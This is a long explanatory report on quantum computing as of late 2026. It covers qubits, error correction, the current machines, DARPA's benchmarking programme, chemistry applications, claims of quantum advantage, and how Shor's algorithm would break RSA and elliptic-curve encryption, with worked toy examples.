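# Governing quantum computers: encryption, export controls and the lessons of other dual-use technologies

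## Quantum computers and their move from theory to engineering

A quantum computer stores information in the quantum states of very small or very cold objects, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, and computes by changing those states in a controlled way. For a few kinds of problem, it needs vastly fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Governments care about two of these problems in particular. A large enough machine could simulate molecules and materials that today's supercomputers cannot. It could also break public-key cryptography, which uses a published key and a secret one to protect most digital communication. Quantum computing was only a theory for decades, and then became delicate laboratory physics. As of late 2026, companies build the machines, rent out time on them and publish delivery dates.

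Officials call a technology dual-use when it has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. Codebreaking is the best-known harmful use of quantum computers, but the US Department of War, in *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026), also expects quantum work in chemistry, materials science and physics to lead to weapons that are "more lethal, cost-effective, and manufacturable". The same program can predict the behaviour of a fertiliser catalyst or an explosive, so nobody can tell by inspecting the hardware whether a machine will be used for harm.

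### Why a quantum computer does not simply try every answer

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, is a weighted combination of 0 and 1 until somebody measures it and gets one or the other. The weights, called amplitudes, can be negative, unlike probabilities (strictly, they are complex numbers). The squared size of an amplitude is the probability of seeing that result. Two qubits together have four amplitudes, one for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11. Every further qubit doubles the count, so 300 qubits have more amplitudes than the visible universe has atoms.

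A single quantum operation acts on all the amplitudes together, but a measurement returns only one result, at random according to the probabilities, and wipes out the rest. If a machine held a million candidate answers with equal weight, one of them right, measuring it would have a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right one, the same as guessing. The popular explanation that a quantum computer tries all the answers at once leaves out this limit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, comes close to that explanation when it tells policymakers that qubits let computers "process more information in parallel".

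Quantum computers make use of interference. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel as well as add. A single qubit is enough to show this. A standard operation called the Hadamard gate turns a 0 into an equal mix, with amplitude 1/√2 on 0 and 1/√2 on 1. It turns a 1 into the same mix with a minus sign on the second part. If a qubit starts as 0 and goes through the gate once, measuring it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it goes through the gate twice before being measured, there are two routes to the result 0 (through 0 or through 1), each with amplitude 1/2, and they add up to 1. The two routes to the result 1 have amplitudes 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The qubit therefore comes back as 0 every time, whereas a coin tossed twice would still give a random result.

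Designing a quantum algorithm means finding a sequence of operations in which the routes to wrong answers cancel and the routes to right answers reinforce each other. That requires some structure in the problem that the algorithm can exploit. Factoring has such structure (a hidden repeating pattern), as does simulating other quantum systems, but most computing tasks have none that anybody knows of. For a blind search through a million items, the best possible quantum method needs about 800 steps, compared with an average of half a million for an ordinary search. This is a far smaller gain than the one for factoring.

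### Errors, and how to correct them

Stray fields, heat and slightly mistimed control pulses disturb amplitudes, and the disturbances accumulate as a computation runs. Helios, a machine from the British-American company Quantinuum, has some of the lowest error rates on record. In *Helios*, Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025) measured about one error in 40,000 operations on single qubits and one in 1,300 on pairs. The pair operations set the limit, because every computation of interest needs them. A machine that works directly on its hardware qubits can run roughly 1/(2ε) operations before noise overwhelms the result, where ε is the error rate. For Helios that is several hundred to a few thousand operations, while useful calculations need hundreds of millions.

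Ordinary computers correct errors by keeping copies of data, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and measuring a qubit to check it destroys the amplitudes. Quantum error correction avoids both problems by spreading the state of one reliable qubit, the logical qubit, across many imperfect hardware devices, the physical qubits. Helper qubits measure joint properties of small groups, such as whether the number of flipped qubits in a group is odd or even. These checks reveal nothing about the stored state, but a change in a check's outcome is a sign of a fault nearby. A program called the decoder, running on an ordinary computer, works out the most likely fault from the pattern of changed checks and adjusts the result. This cycle repeats throughout the computation.

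The best-known scheme is the surface code, in which the qubits sit on a square grid and each one interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Its strength depends on the code distance d, the smallest number of separate faults that can together corrupt the logical qubit without any check catching them. Enlarging the grid raises d, but it also adds components that can fail. Which effect wins depends on whether the physical error rate p lies below a critical value, the threshold p_th. Below it, the usual rule of thumb for the logical error rate per cycle of checks is

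p_L ≈ 0.1 × (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2), at a cost of about 2d² physical qubits.

*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) gives the same power law, and *Quantum Technologies* (2026) gives the size of the idealised grid as 2d² − 1 qubits. The 0.1 is a rough constant from simulations.

With a physical error rate of 0.1%, a threshold of 1% and d = 25, the ratio p/p_th is one tenth and the exponent is 13, which gives 10^-13. The factor of 0.1 brings the logical error rate down to about 10^-14. The grid needs 2 × 625 = 1,250 physical qubits. The result is sensitive to both d and the physical error rate. With d = 3, the same hardware has a logical error rate of 0.1%, equal to the physical rate, so using about 18 qubits gives no improvement. If the physical error rate is 0.5%, the 1,250 qubits achieve a logical error rate of only about 10^-5,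 a billion times worse. A fivefold reduction in the physical error rate can therefore matter more than adding a large number of qubits.

### From proposals to working error correction

In 1981 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that simulating nature well would take a computer that obeyed quantum mechanics, and in 1985 David Deutsch described a general-purpose machine of that kind. The subject interested mainly specialists until 1994, when Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers and for solving the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. The next year Shor devised an early quantum error-correcting code. By the end of the decade theorists had proved that a quantum computation could run for any length of time if its error rate stayed below some threshold.

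Showing this on hardware took another quarter of a century. In 2021 Google's researchers suppressed errors, but only one type at a time. In 2023 they compared surface codes of distance 3 and 5, and the larger code had a slightly lower error, 2.91% per cycle against 3.03%. Their next chip, Willow, gave much clearer evidence. A distance-7 memory on 101 of its qubits had an error of 0.143% per cycle, and each increase of two in the distance cut the error by a factor of 2.14.

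Quantinuum's October 2026 result is much stronger. Lavasani and colleagues ran the colour code, a relative of the surface code, on Helios at distances 3, 5 and 7, using 13, 37 and 73 qubits. The logical error per cycle fell from 550 in a million to 38 and then to 5, about twelvefold at each step. The last figure rests on three failures in 29,000 runs of twenty cycles each, so its error bars are wide. The team decoded the results afterwards, with a program generally too slow to keep pace with the machine. Faster neural-network decoders still beat the threshold, with the error falling seven- to eightfold per step.

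If Willow's trend continued at a factor of 2.14, reaching the 10^-14 of the worked example would take a distance of about 75, and more than 11,000 physical qubits for a single logical one. If the Helios trend continued at a factor of 12, it would take under a thousand. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond a few measured points, and rare faults may make them wrong. In long tests on Willow, Google's researchers found bursts of correlated errors about once an hour, and a larger code does not automatically remove those.

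### The machines of late 2026

Superconducting chips are one of the three leading kinds of hardware. They are fast, but their qubits are fixed in place and interact mainly with their neighbours. Google's Willow has 105 qubits and an average two-qubit error of about 0.3%, according to its specification sheet. IBM's comparable chip has 156 qubits. Manufacturing also leaves some components worse than others. McLauchlan, Nixon and Drouet (2026), in *Error-Corrected Memory and Logic on a Heavy-Hex Superconducting-Qubit Processor*, cut logical errors by up to 35% on a 156-qubit chip, partly by leaving out its worst qubits and connections and discarding suspect runs. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found that a larger code distance lowered the logical error per cycle on another IBM machine, Nighthawk r2.

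Trapped-ion machines such as Helios hold charged atoms in electric fields and move them about, so any qubit can interact with any other, but this makes the machines slow. Neutral-atom machines hold uncharged atoms in place with laser light and can fit in far more of them. The largest array has 6,100 atoms, though nobody has yet computed with it, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. A Harvard-led group reported error correction with up to 448 atoms in 2025. Its surface-code error fell by a factor of 2.14, the same as Willow's, but this is a coincidence, since the Harvard figure comes from a four-round test that used information about lost atoms and Willow's is a fit across code sizes. Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) reports a similar fall in logical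 errors as the company added atoms.

Counts of logical qubits are hard to compare because they depend on how well the qubits are protected from errors. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, notes that its code has distance 2, which means it can detect an error but not repair it, so the operator has to discard the run. Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, encoded 94 logical qubits in the 98 physical qubits of Helios with a code that only detects errors. With a distance-4 code they encoded 48, and discarded nearly two in five attempts when they tested its correction cycle. The distance-7 memory used 73 of Helios's physical qubits for one logical qubit.

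Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) offer a better measure in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*. They ran random test circuits of increasing size directly on physical qubits and recorded the number of operations in the largest one whose output was still clearly distinguishable from noise. They compared the results with the size of circuit needed to analyse FeMoco within five days. FeMoco is an iron–molybdenum cluster that bacteria use to fix nitrogen.

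| Machine | Physical qubits | Qubits in best circuit | Operations in best circuit | Operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Willow (superconducting) | 105 | 6 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM ibm_boston (superconducting) | 156 | 6 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 (trapped ions) | 56 | 12 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios-1 (trapped ions) | 98 | 16 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Needed for FeMoco | – | 1,459 (logical) | 340 million | 800 |

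The machines are already fast enough, or nearly so, but they fall short in size by a factor of more than 200,000. Proctor and colleagues calculate that the historical trend in uncorrected hardware would not close the gap until between 2050 and 2070, so any earlier date depends on error correction. Their one test of fully fault-tolerant computing, on Helios, reached 40 operations. Several team members work for Quantinuum, whose machines ranked highest, though the ranking follows from published error rates and from which qubits can interact.

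Those 40 operations also show how much harder it is to compute with logical qubits than to store information in them. Error-correcting codes easily protect one family of operations, but an ordinary computer can simulate any circuit that uses only that family. The remaining operations consume "magic states", which take substantial resources to prepare. Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026), in *Bringing the magic*, announced that Google had produced them on its own hardware with a method called cultivation, which needs fewer resources. According to Yicai's *谷歌量子计算取得新突破，Willow芯片错误率降低约40倍* (2026), a Chinese business news report, the method cut errors about fortyfold by detecting and rejecting faulty states. Older techniques might have taken up to 95% of a machine's capacity. Google has not yet shown that cultivation works at larger scale.

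IBM (2026) expects to deliver Starling, its first fault-tolerant system, in 2029. Quantinuum promises a scalable fault-tolerant machine by the same year, and TechSpot describes the planned system, Apollo, as having thousands of physical qubits and hundreds of logical ones. Both firms are raising money and selling machines, but their roadmaps deserve some weight because error rates have been falling. No experiment has yet come near what they describe.

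### How DARPA tests the promises

The most serious outside check on such claims is the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, started in July 2024. It grew out of a smaller pilot programme. The aim is to find out whether any approach can reach "utility scale" by 2033, meaning that the machine's computational value exceeds its cost. Firms go through three stages:

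- In Stage A, which lasts six months and pays up to $1 million, a firm describes a complete machine and a plausible path to building it.
- In Stage B, which lasts a year and pays up to $15 million, it writes a detailed research plan, with the risks and the prototypes that would reduce them.
- In Stage C, which pays up to $300 million, a government team tests whether the machine can work as designed.

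Nearly 20 companies entered Stage A in the first round, after DARPA (2025) reviewed their abstracts and had each firm present to US experts for a day. Eleven reached Stage B in November 2025. In October 2026, Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in Stage C. Each of the six is developing a different kind of qubit.

DARPA's stages are not a reliable ranking of the companies. Google is in Stage A and Quantinuum in Stage B, though they have the best published error-correction results on superconducting and trapped-ion hardware respectively. Firms joined at different times, and the public list omits any that are between contracts. Advancing a stage also means less than the press releases suggest. IBM's research director said that reaching Stage C "validates the strength of IBM's path", but DARPA has so far approved only a plan, and hardware testing comes next.

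DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. It reasons that different technologies face different obstacles, so a problem that stops one firm may not stop the others. DARPA has seen confidential plans from more than 20 organisations, so its forecast is better informed than most. However, it has not published the calculation behind the forecast, and building a machine that is commercially useful in chemistry is a different goal from building one that can break encryption.

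### What engineering changes for policy

While quantum computing was only theory, governments could do little about it except fund physicists. Now that machines exist, officials can count them, firms can trade them, spies can steal their designs, and states can require export licences for them. Policy questions have therefore become more practical, and most concern dates, thresholds or access. A recent US executive order on quantum innovation has already set several agencies to work on their own programmes.

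Governments have to decide how far to trust the projected dates of 2029 and 2033, because encryption must be replaced before a capable machine exists. Setting regulatory thresholds is difficult because the most obvious measure, the number of physical qubits, is misleading. ibm_boston has more than one and a half times as many qubits as Helios but ran a circuit about one seventh the size. A rule based on error rates or circuit size would track capability better but would be harder for inspectors to check. More than 340 organisations use IBM's quantum computers, and the Nighthawk r2 experiment ran on a machine that researchers access through the cloud, so customs officers would have had no shipment to stop.

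## What quantum technology is good for, and how strong the evidence is

The argument for building large quantum computers rests mainly on chemistry and materials science. Ordinary computers struggle to simulate many electrons that strongly affect one another. Because electrons obey quantum mechanics, a quantum computer should do this better. It is much less clear that quantum computers will beat the best ordinary methods on problems anyone would pay to solve.

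### How a quantum computer would simulate a molecule

Chemists usually start with the ground-state energy, the lowest energy a molecule's electrons can have with its nuclei in fixed positions. Comparing this energy at successive stages of a reaction shows which steps are slow. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in an energy barrier changes the predicted speed of a reaction tenfold. Chemists therefore aim for errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which they call chemical accuracy. For the standard model of FeMoco, the nitrogen-fixing cluster, this means calculating the total energy to within one part in 14 million.

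That model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, each of which can hold two electrons of opposite spin. There are about 10^35 ways to arrange the electrons, and the true state is a weighted combination of them all. No ordinary computer can store that many weights. In most molecules, one arrangement has most of the weight, so chemists can start from it and add corrections. In FeMoco, however, the spins of the unpaired electrons on seven iron atoms can line up in many ways with almost the same energy, and a calculation that starts from the wrong one may never reach the right one.

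A quantum computer would go about it as follows:

1. An ordinary computer picks out the orbitals that matter most, the active space, and treats the remaining electrons approximately.
2. Each orbital gets two qubits, one for each spin, and a 1 means that an electron is there. The 76 orbitals take 152 qubits, which have enough amplitudes for all 10^35 weights.
3. The machine prepares a starting state from an approximate calculation on an ordinary computer. The chance that a run returns the ground-state energy equals the squared overlap between this state and the true ground state.
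4. The machine applies operations that imitate the passage of time. The amplitudes of a state with a definite energy rotate at a rate proportional to that energy.
5. Helper qubits pick up the rotation, and interference turns it into a number. This is quantum phase estimation. Each further binary digit of the energy doubles the length of the run.

The last step is the main reason the gate counts are so large. Errors also enter in several places, and *quantum advantage* estimates have to budget for all of them. *Split-Evolution Quantum Phase Estimation for Particle-Conserving Hamiltonians* (2026) divides its error budget equally among four sources: simplifying the energy formula, breaking time into steps, approximating rotations with the available gates, and reading out the energy with limited precision.

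In the third step, the quantum computer depends on an ordinary one. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) compared starting states from two runs of the same standard method on one molecule. Their squared overlaps with the reference state differed by a factor of more than ten billion. Starting from the state with the smaller overlap, phase estimation would almost never return the right energy.

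Physicists who study materials often want to know how a system changes over time, such as how a magnet behaves after a sudden change in an applied field. These problems are hard for ordinary computers because the correlations between particles spread as time passes. On a quantum computer, physicists can stop after the fourth step and measure, which takes far fewer operations. Several recent claims of an advantage over ordinary computers involve such problems.

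### What FeMoco would take

A 2017 estimate for a smaller FeMoco model, with 54 orbitals, was 111 logical qubits and about 10^15 of the resource-intensive gates that consume magic states. According to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025), better algorithms have since cut the number of gates about three-million-fold, to 340 million, but raised the number of logical qubits about tenfold, to 1,137.

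Google's researchers then reduced the number of physical qubits needed. In *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026) packed idle logical qubits more tightly and redesigned the circuits that look up the molecule's data. They assume that one gate in a thousand fails and that a cycle of error checks takes a microsecond. Willow's average two-qubit error is about three times the rate they assume, and their smallest machine would have 570 times as many qubits as IBM's 156-qubit chip.

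Alice & Bob, a French company that develops cat qubits, has a much smaller estimate. Cat qubits store information in a microwave field, which makes one of the two types of error extremely rare, so the machine mostly has to correct the other. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) estimate that the 54-orbital model needs 6,808 cat qubits. Their calculation neglects the rare type of error, which is safe only if it occurs no more than about once in 10^16 operations. If it occurs once in 10^11, the number rises to about 12,000.

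| Design for the 54-orbital model | Physical qubits | Time for one energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low and colleagues, earlier estimate | 3.2 million | 3 hours |
| Low and colleagues, fewest qubits | 89,000 | under a month |
| Low and colleagues, intermediate | 200,000 | under a day |
| Low and colleagues, least qubit-time overall | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues, cat qubits | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |

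The 76-orbital model needs more computing resources. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) estimates that it would take 8.7 hours on 4.4 million superconducting qubits, using Google's earlier layout. On trapped ions, which are slower, Koh and colleagues estimate 1.4 days and between 6 million and 16 million qubits, depending on how much of the machinery for moving ions they count.

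### Ordinary computers and AI on the same problem

In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the ground-state energy of the 76-orbital FeMoco model on ordinary computers. They realised that the difficulty lay in ranking many fairly simple states, whereas earlier work had treated the problem as one very complicated state. They started from 78,750 guesses, kept 840, and applied increasingly accurate methods to those. Two quite different methods then gave energies within about 0.6 kilocalories per mole of each other.

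The work took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. Zhai and colleagues calculate that the Frontier supercomputer, used with perfect efficiency, could do it in under a minute, compared with 8.6 hours for the quantum estimate. But both of their classical methods needed extrapolation. The lowest upper limit on the energy that one of them strictly guarantees is nearly 9 kilocalories per mole above the final answer, and closing that gap without extrapolating would take Frontier about 23 hours. Low and colleagues object that such methods come with no guarantee and may not carry over to larger molecules. That objection is fair for future molecules, but FeMoco is no longer a problem that only a quantum computer can solve. Kroell and colleagues accept this and treat FeMoco purely as a benchmark.

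Koh and colleagues assumed an optimistic price of $7,000 an hour for a whole quantum computer and found that classical computing was still cheaper for six of seven chemistry targets. For the seventh, FeMoco, the cheaper option depended on which classical method they used. Their estimates are for a slow trapped-ion machine, and a faster one would do better at the same hourly price. The best argument I know of for the quantum approach is their finding that published energies for a model of the drug-metabolising enzyme P450 were wrong by up to 20 times chemical accuracy, although the calculations had passed the usual convergence tests. However, another classical method exposed the error.

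Machine learning also competes with quantum computers here. Neural networks can store a compressed approximation of a quantum state, and physicists already use them alongside older methods. Zhai and colleagues suggest also training models on accurate energies from ordinary computers, then using them to follow the whole nitrogenase reaction. Because the atoms move during the reaction, this requires thousands of energies. At 1.1 hours each and $7,000 an hour, a thousand energies from a quantum computer would take 46 days and cost $7.7 million. Quantum computers may therefore be most useful for supplying a few trusted values to train or check such models.

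### Claims of quantum advantage

Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer completes a computation that no ordinary computer can match in a reasonable time. Google made the best-known early claim in 2019, when its 53-qubit chip took 200 seconds to sample the output of random circuits. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same task, but that estimate applied to one particular algorithm. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) recounts how better algorithms cut the time to days, then hours, then less than the chip had taken.

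*Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) nevertheless argues that it has. Google, Quantinuum and a Chinese group have since repeated the experiment with 56 to 98 qubits, and nobody has simulated these later versions. Fewer than half of the researchers in Hangleiter's informal poll agreed that an advantage exists, partly, he thinks, because they remember only that the 2019 result was later simulated. He also concedes that sampling random circuits is nearly useless.

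Claims from 2025 and 2026 are closer to scientific use. D-Wave, a Canadian company, builds annealers, which gradually steer a network of qubits from one magnetic arrangement to another and cannot run arbitrary circuits. King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) used one to simulate disordered magnets driven quickly through a phase transition, as described in *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*. *Science* published the result in March 2025. They estimated that the largest cases would take the Frontier supercomputer millions of years with the best classical method they had tested.

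That same month, *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025) reported a classical method that follows the layout of the magnet. It had smaller errors than the annealer on two of the layouts and similar errors on another. D-Wave's researchers replied in a *Comment on* that paper (2025) that the new method narrows the range of problems beyond classical reach but does not eliminate it. *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) narrowed the range further, coming close to the annealer's accuracy on all four layouts, including a densely connected one where similar methods had failed. The method had trouble with larger versions of one three-dimensional layout, and most of the tests were on magnets small enough to have a reliable classical answer, so the question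 is still open for the largest cases.

Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, from October 2025, has held up better. Willow ran a circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured how far the disturbance had spread. This took 2.1 hours, compared with an estimated 3.2 years on a supercomputer, according to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review from Multiverse Computing, which works on the rival classical methods. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) tested the kind of method that succeeded against D-Wave and found that it fails on this experiment, because the circuit creates too much entanglement to compress. Specialists expected that method to do badly, so its failure is only modest evidence that other classical methods would fail.

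Researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago tried to find a way to check a quantum computer's results when no ordinary computer can reproduce them (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*). They began with a circuit that ordinary computers simulate easily, so they could measure how well the machine ran it. They then added gates that make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where the error checks would not react to them. This let them apply the same quality measurement to the harder circuit. Their final version used 64 data qubits and 314 added gates, and produced 1,389 samples in about 14 minutes with a certified fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 is perfect.

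The claim lasted less than four months. Other researchers had already simulated the first version, which had its qubits in a line, and the team had responded by arranging them in a ring. In November 2026 Qiu and colleagues matched the ring version on eight graphics processors, in the same time and with a fidelity of at least 0.908. They attribute their success to the checks, because good checks leave few places for the hard gates early in the circuit, and gates added late add little work to a classical simulation. Only one of the 314 hard gates fell in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers. Qiu and colleagues found that this weakness depends on the circuit, so future designs may avoid it.

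IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presented two other claims on the same day in July. One, by Qedma, RIKEN and BlueQubit, uses a technique that estimates and subtracts the effect of noise. In the other, IBM (2026) and the company Algorithmiq simulated a material made of dissimilar parts. Both claims are closer to materials science than random sampling is, and they should wait as long as the earlier claims did before being accepted.

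### Why search and optimisation gain less

Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm is the standard quantum method for blind search. It starts with the same amplitude, 1/√N, on each of N items. Each step flips the sign of the right item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average. The flip puts the right item's amplitude below the average, so the reflection raises it, at first by about 2/√N, and slightly lowers all the others. After about (π/4)√N steps, a measurement almost certainly gives the right item. Further steps would lower its amplitude again.

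Grover's algorithm needs about 785,000 steps to search a list of 10^12 items, while an ordinary computer needs up to 10^12 checks. But each quantum step has to run the whole check on error-corrected qubits. If that takes 10,000 slow gates in a row at 10 microseconds each, a step lasts 0.1 seconds and the search takes about 22 hours. An ordinary computer that checks 10^9 items a second can check the whole list in about 17 minutes.

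The quantum computer is faster on long enough lists, because its search time grows only with the square root of the list's length. At these speeds, it matches one ordinary machine at about 6 × 10^15 items, when both take 71 days. It matches a thousand ordinary machines only on a search that takes about 195 years. The items also have to come from a formula that the quantum computer can evaluate, since loading a stored list would itself take 10^12 reads.

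Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The proof establishes that quantum algorithms can read their input exponentially fewer times than classical ones only when the problem has structure, which blind search lacks. Scheduling, routing and portfolio selection often have little structure that anyone knows how to use. For these problems, the quantum methods with firm guarantees mostly offer speedups like Grover's. People can judge the others, including annealing, only by trying them and comparing the results with those of classical methods. D-Wave markets its machines for logistics, but its strongest claim was about simulating magnets.

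### Sensors and networks

Quantum sensors are further along than quantum computers, because the sensitivity to stray fields that ruins a computation is useful in a detector. Atomic clocks have kept time on navigation satellites for decades. Newer devices measure acceleration by dropping a cloud of very cold atoms and using laser pulses to split and recombine each atom's path. Acceleration shifts the resulting interference pattern by an amount proportional to the square of the time between pulses.

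Geologists already use commercial quantum sensors to measure gravity, and in 2022 a team at the University of Birmingham used a quantum gravity sensor to find a tunnel under a road. In medicine, quantum sensors that detect the brain's magnetic field work at room temperature and fit into a helmet, so patients can move during a scan. Quantum navigation is at the trial stage. Armed forces want it because an enemy can jam satellite signals but not gravity or inertia, and the US military's X-37B spaceplane carried a quantum inertial sensor into orbit in August 2025.

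Quantum networks send quantum states between distant places, usually on single particles of light. Fibre absorbs about 99% of these particles over 100 kilometres, and amplifiers cannot help because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Repeaters, which would extend the range, are still in the laboratory. The main product today is quantum key distribution, which is a way to share secret keys and also interests armed forces. In the longer run, networks may matter more for joining small quantum computers into large ones. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* roughly estimates that simulating FeMoco would take at least 50 linked modules of 10,000 atoms each.

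### Does useful chemistry need a codebreaking machine?

Many people argue that governments cannot develop quantum computers for chemistry without also gaining the ability to break encryption, because both tasks need a fault-tolerant machine of about the same size. Published estimates of the machine size required support a weaker version of this argument.

| Calculation | Logical qubits | Costly gates | Cat qubits and time |
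| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FeMoco, 54 orbitals | 173 to 1,137 | 0.34 billion with the most qubits, 2 billion in the cat-qubit design | 6,808 for 23.6 hours |
| FeMoco, 76 orbitals | 215 to 1,352 | 6.9 billion in the cat-qubit design | 7,462 for 3.3 days |
| Breaking public-key encryption | low thousands | billions | 22,593 for 3.1 days (2,048-bit RSA) |

The lower ends of the chemistry ranges come from *Quantum Simulation of First-Quantised Chemistry with a Sum-of-Squares Representation* (2026), and the general figures for attacks come from Hangleiter. Chemistry and attacks need similar numbers of gates, but their qubit counts overlap only loosely. On cat qubits, according to an RSA estimate cited by Kroell and colleagues, the attack takes about three times as many qubits as simulating FeMoco, so a machine built just large enough for FeMoco could not run it. The gap is widest for RSA because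 elliptic-curve keys are easier to break.

In practice the gap is probably smaller, because the chemistry machines with the fewest qubits are very slow. Google's 89,000-qubit design would take most of a month to calculate a single energy, and a chemist studying a reaction wants many. Anyone selling the machine to industry would prefer something like the version with 1.1 million qubits, which takes about an hour. A factor of three is also small compared with how fast the estimates change. Low and colleagues cut their own by a factor of 36 in one paper.

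Cost may even reverse the order, and the first use that clearly justifies the cost of a large machine could be an attack on encryption. For chemistry, a quantum computer has to produce answers more cheaply than an ordinary supercomputer, which Koh and colleagues found unlikely for most of their targets. Ordinary supercomputers can't break a strong key, and a single key may be worth days of quantum computing to an intelligence agency at almost any price.

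The argument does not apply to all quantum hardware. Quantum sensors cannot break codes. D-Wave's annealers, one of which has more than 5,000 qubits, cannot run Shor's algorithm however large they are.

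## How a quantum computer breaks encryption, and how large it must be

No existing quantum computer can break the encryption that people use. Specialists call a machine that could do so a cryptographically relevant quantum computer. The method it would use, Shor's algorithm, has been public since 1994, and *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the attacks on two common types of key in a language that lets a computer check the proofs. The open questions are about the machine, including how large it must be. Published estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break the same RSA key range from a billion down to about 21,000, depending on the year and the hardware that the researchers assume.

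### Public-key cryptography

Traditional, or symmetric, cryptography uses one secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so two people must share the key before they can exchange encrypted messages. Its standard cipher today is AES. Public-key cryptography solves the problem of sharing that first key. Each person creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but decrypting it takes the secret one. The owner can also sign a document with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the published key. Web traffic, messaging apps, software updates and electronic passports all depend on public-key cryptography.

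RSA, the older of the two common kinds, relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy and recovering them from the product being hard. If the primes are 3 and 11, the owner publishes their product, 33, together with an exponent, say 3. To send the number 4, somebody computes 4³ = 64, divides it by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 again and gets 4 back as the remainder. The owner finds the 7 from the primes. Multiplied by the published exponent, it gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can find the 7 as well.

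The product in a real RSA key is usually 2,048 bits long, or 617 digits. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), the best attack with ordinary computers takes about 2^112 operations. A supercomputer doing 10^18 of them a second would need about 160 million years.

Elliptic-curve cryptography, the newer kind, uses points on a curve and a rule for adding them. A starting point P is public. The secret key is a number k, and the public key is the point Q, the sum of k copies of P. Repeated doubling lets a computer calculate Q in a few hundred additions even when k has 256 bits, but nobody knows a quick way to find k from Q on an ordinary computer.

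Public-key operations are slow, so software mostly uses them to agree on a fresh AES key and then encrypts the data with AES. Anyone who breaks the public-key step gets the AES key, however strong AES is.

### Shor's algorithm, worked through for 15

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into the search for a repeating pattern. For N = 15 it goes as follows:

1. Pick a number a that is smaller than N and shares no factor with it. Here a = 7.
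2. Find the period r, the number of steps after which the powers of a start to repeat when divided by N. The remainders of 7, 49, 343 and 2,401 are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the sequence starts again, so r = 4.
3. Check that r is even and that a^(r/2) is not one less than a multiple of N. Here 7² = 49, which leaves 4 and passes.
4. Since 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15 and equals (49 − 1) × (49 + 1), the product 48 × 50 contains both prime factors of 15. Neither 48 nor 50 is itself a multiple of 15, so each must contain one of the two. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5.

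Only the second step, finding the period, needs a quantum computer. Ordinary computers can find the greatest common divisor of two 600-digit numbers almost instantly with Euclid's algorithm. But the period for a real key typically has around 600 digits, so no computer could list the powers until they repeat.

The quantum computer finds the period without listing anything. For N = 15, eight qubits start in an equal mix of all exponents x from 0 to 255. The machine then computes the remainder of 7^x divided by 15 in a second group of qubits. Since the circuit acts on all the amplitudes together, one pass pairs every exponent with its remainder. If a measurement of the second group gives 4, the first group then holds only the exponents that lead to 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 254. They are four apart, which is the period, but measuring the first group now would return just one of them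 at random.

An operation called the quantum Fourier transform reveals the spacing. Each of the 64 remaining exponents contributes to every possible outcome c, from 0 to 255, and each contribution is rotated by 4c/256 of a full circle from the one before. If c is a multiple of 64, this is a whole number of turns, so all the contributions point the same way and add up. For every other c, they spread evenly around the circle and cancel. A measurement therefore gives 0, 64, 128 or 192, each with probability one quarter.

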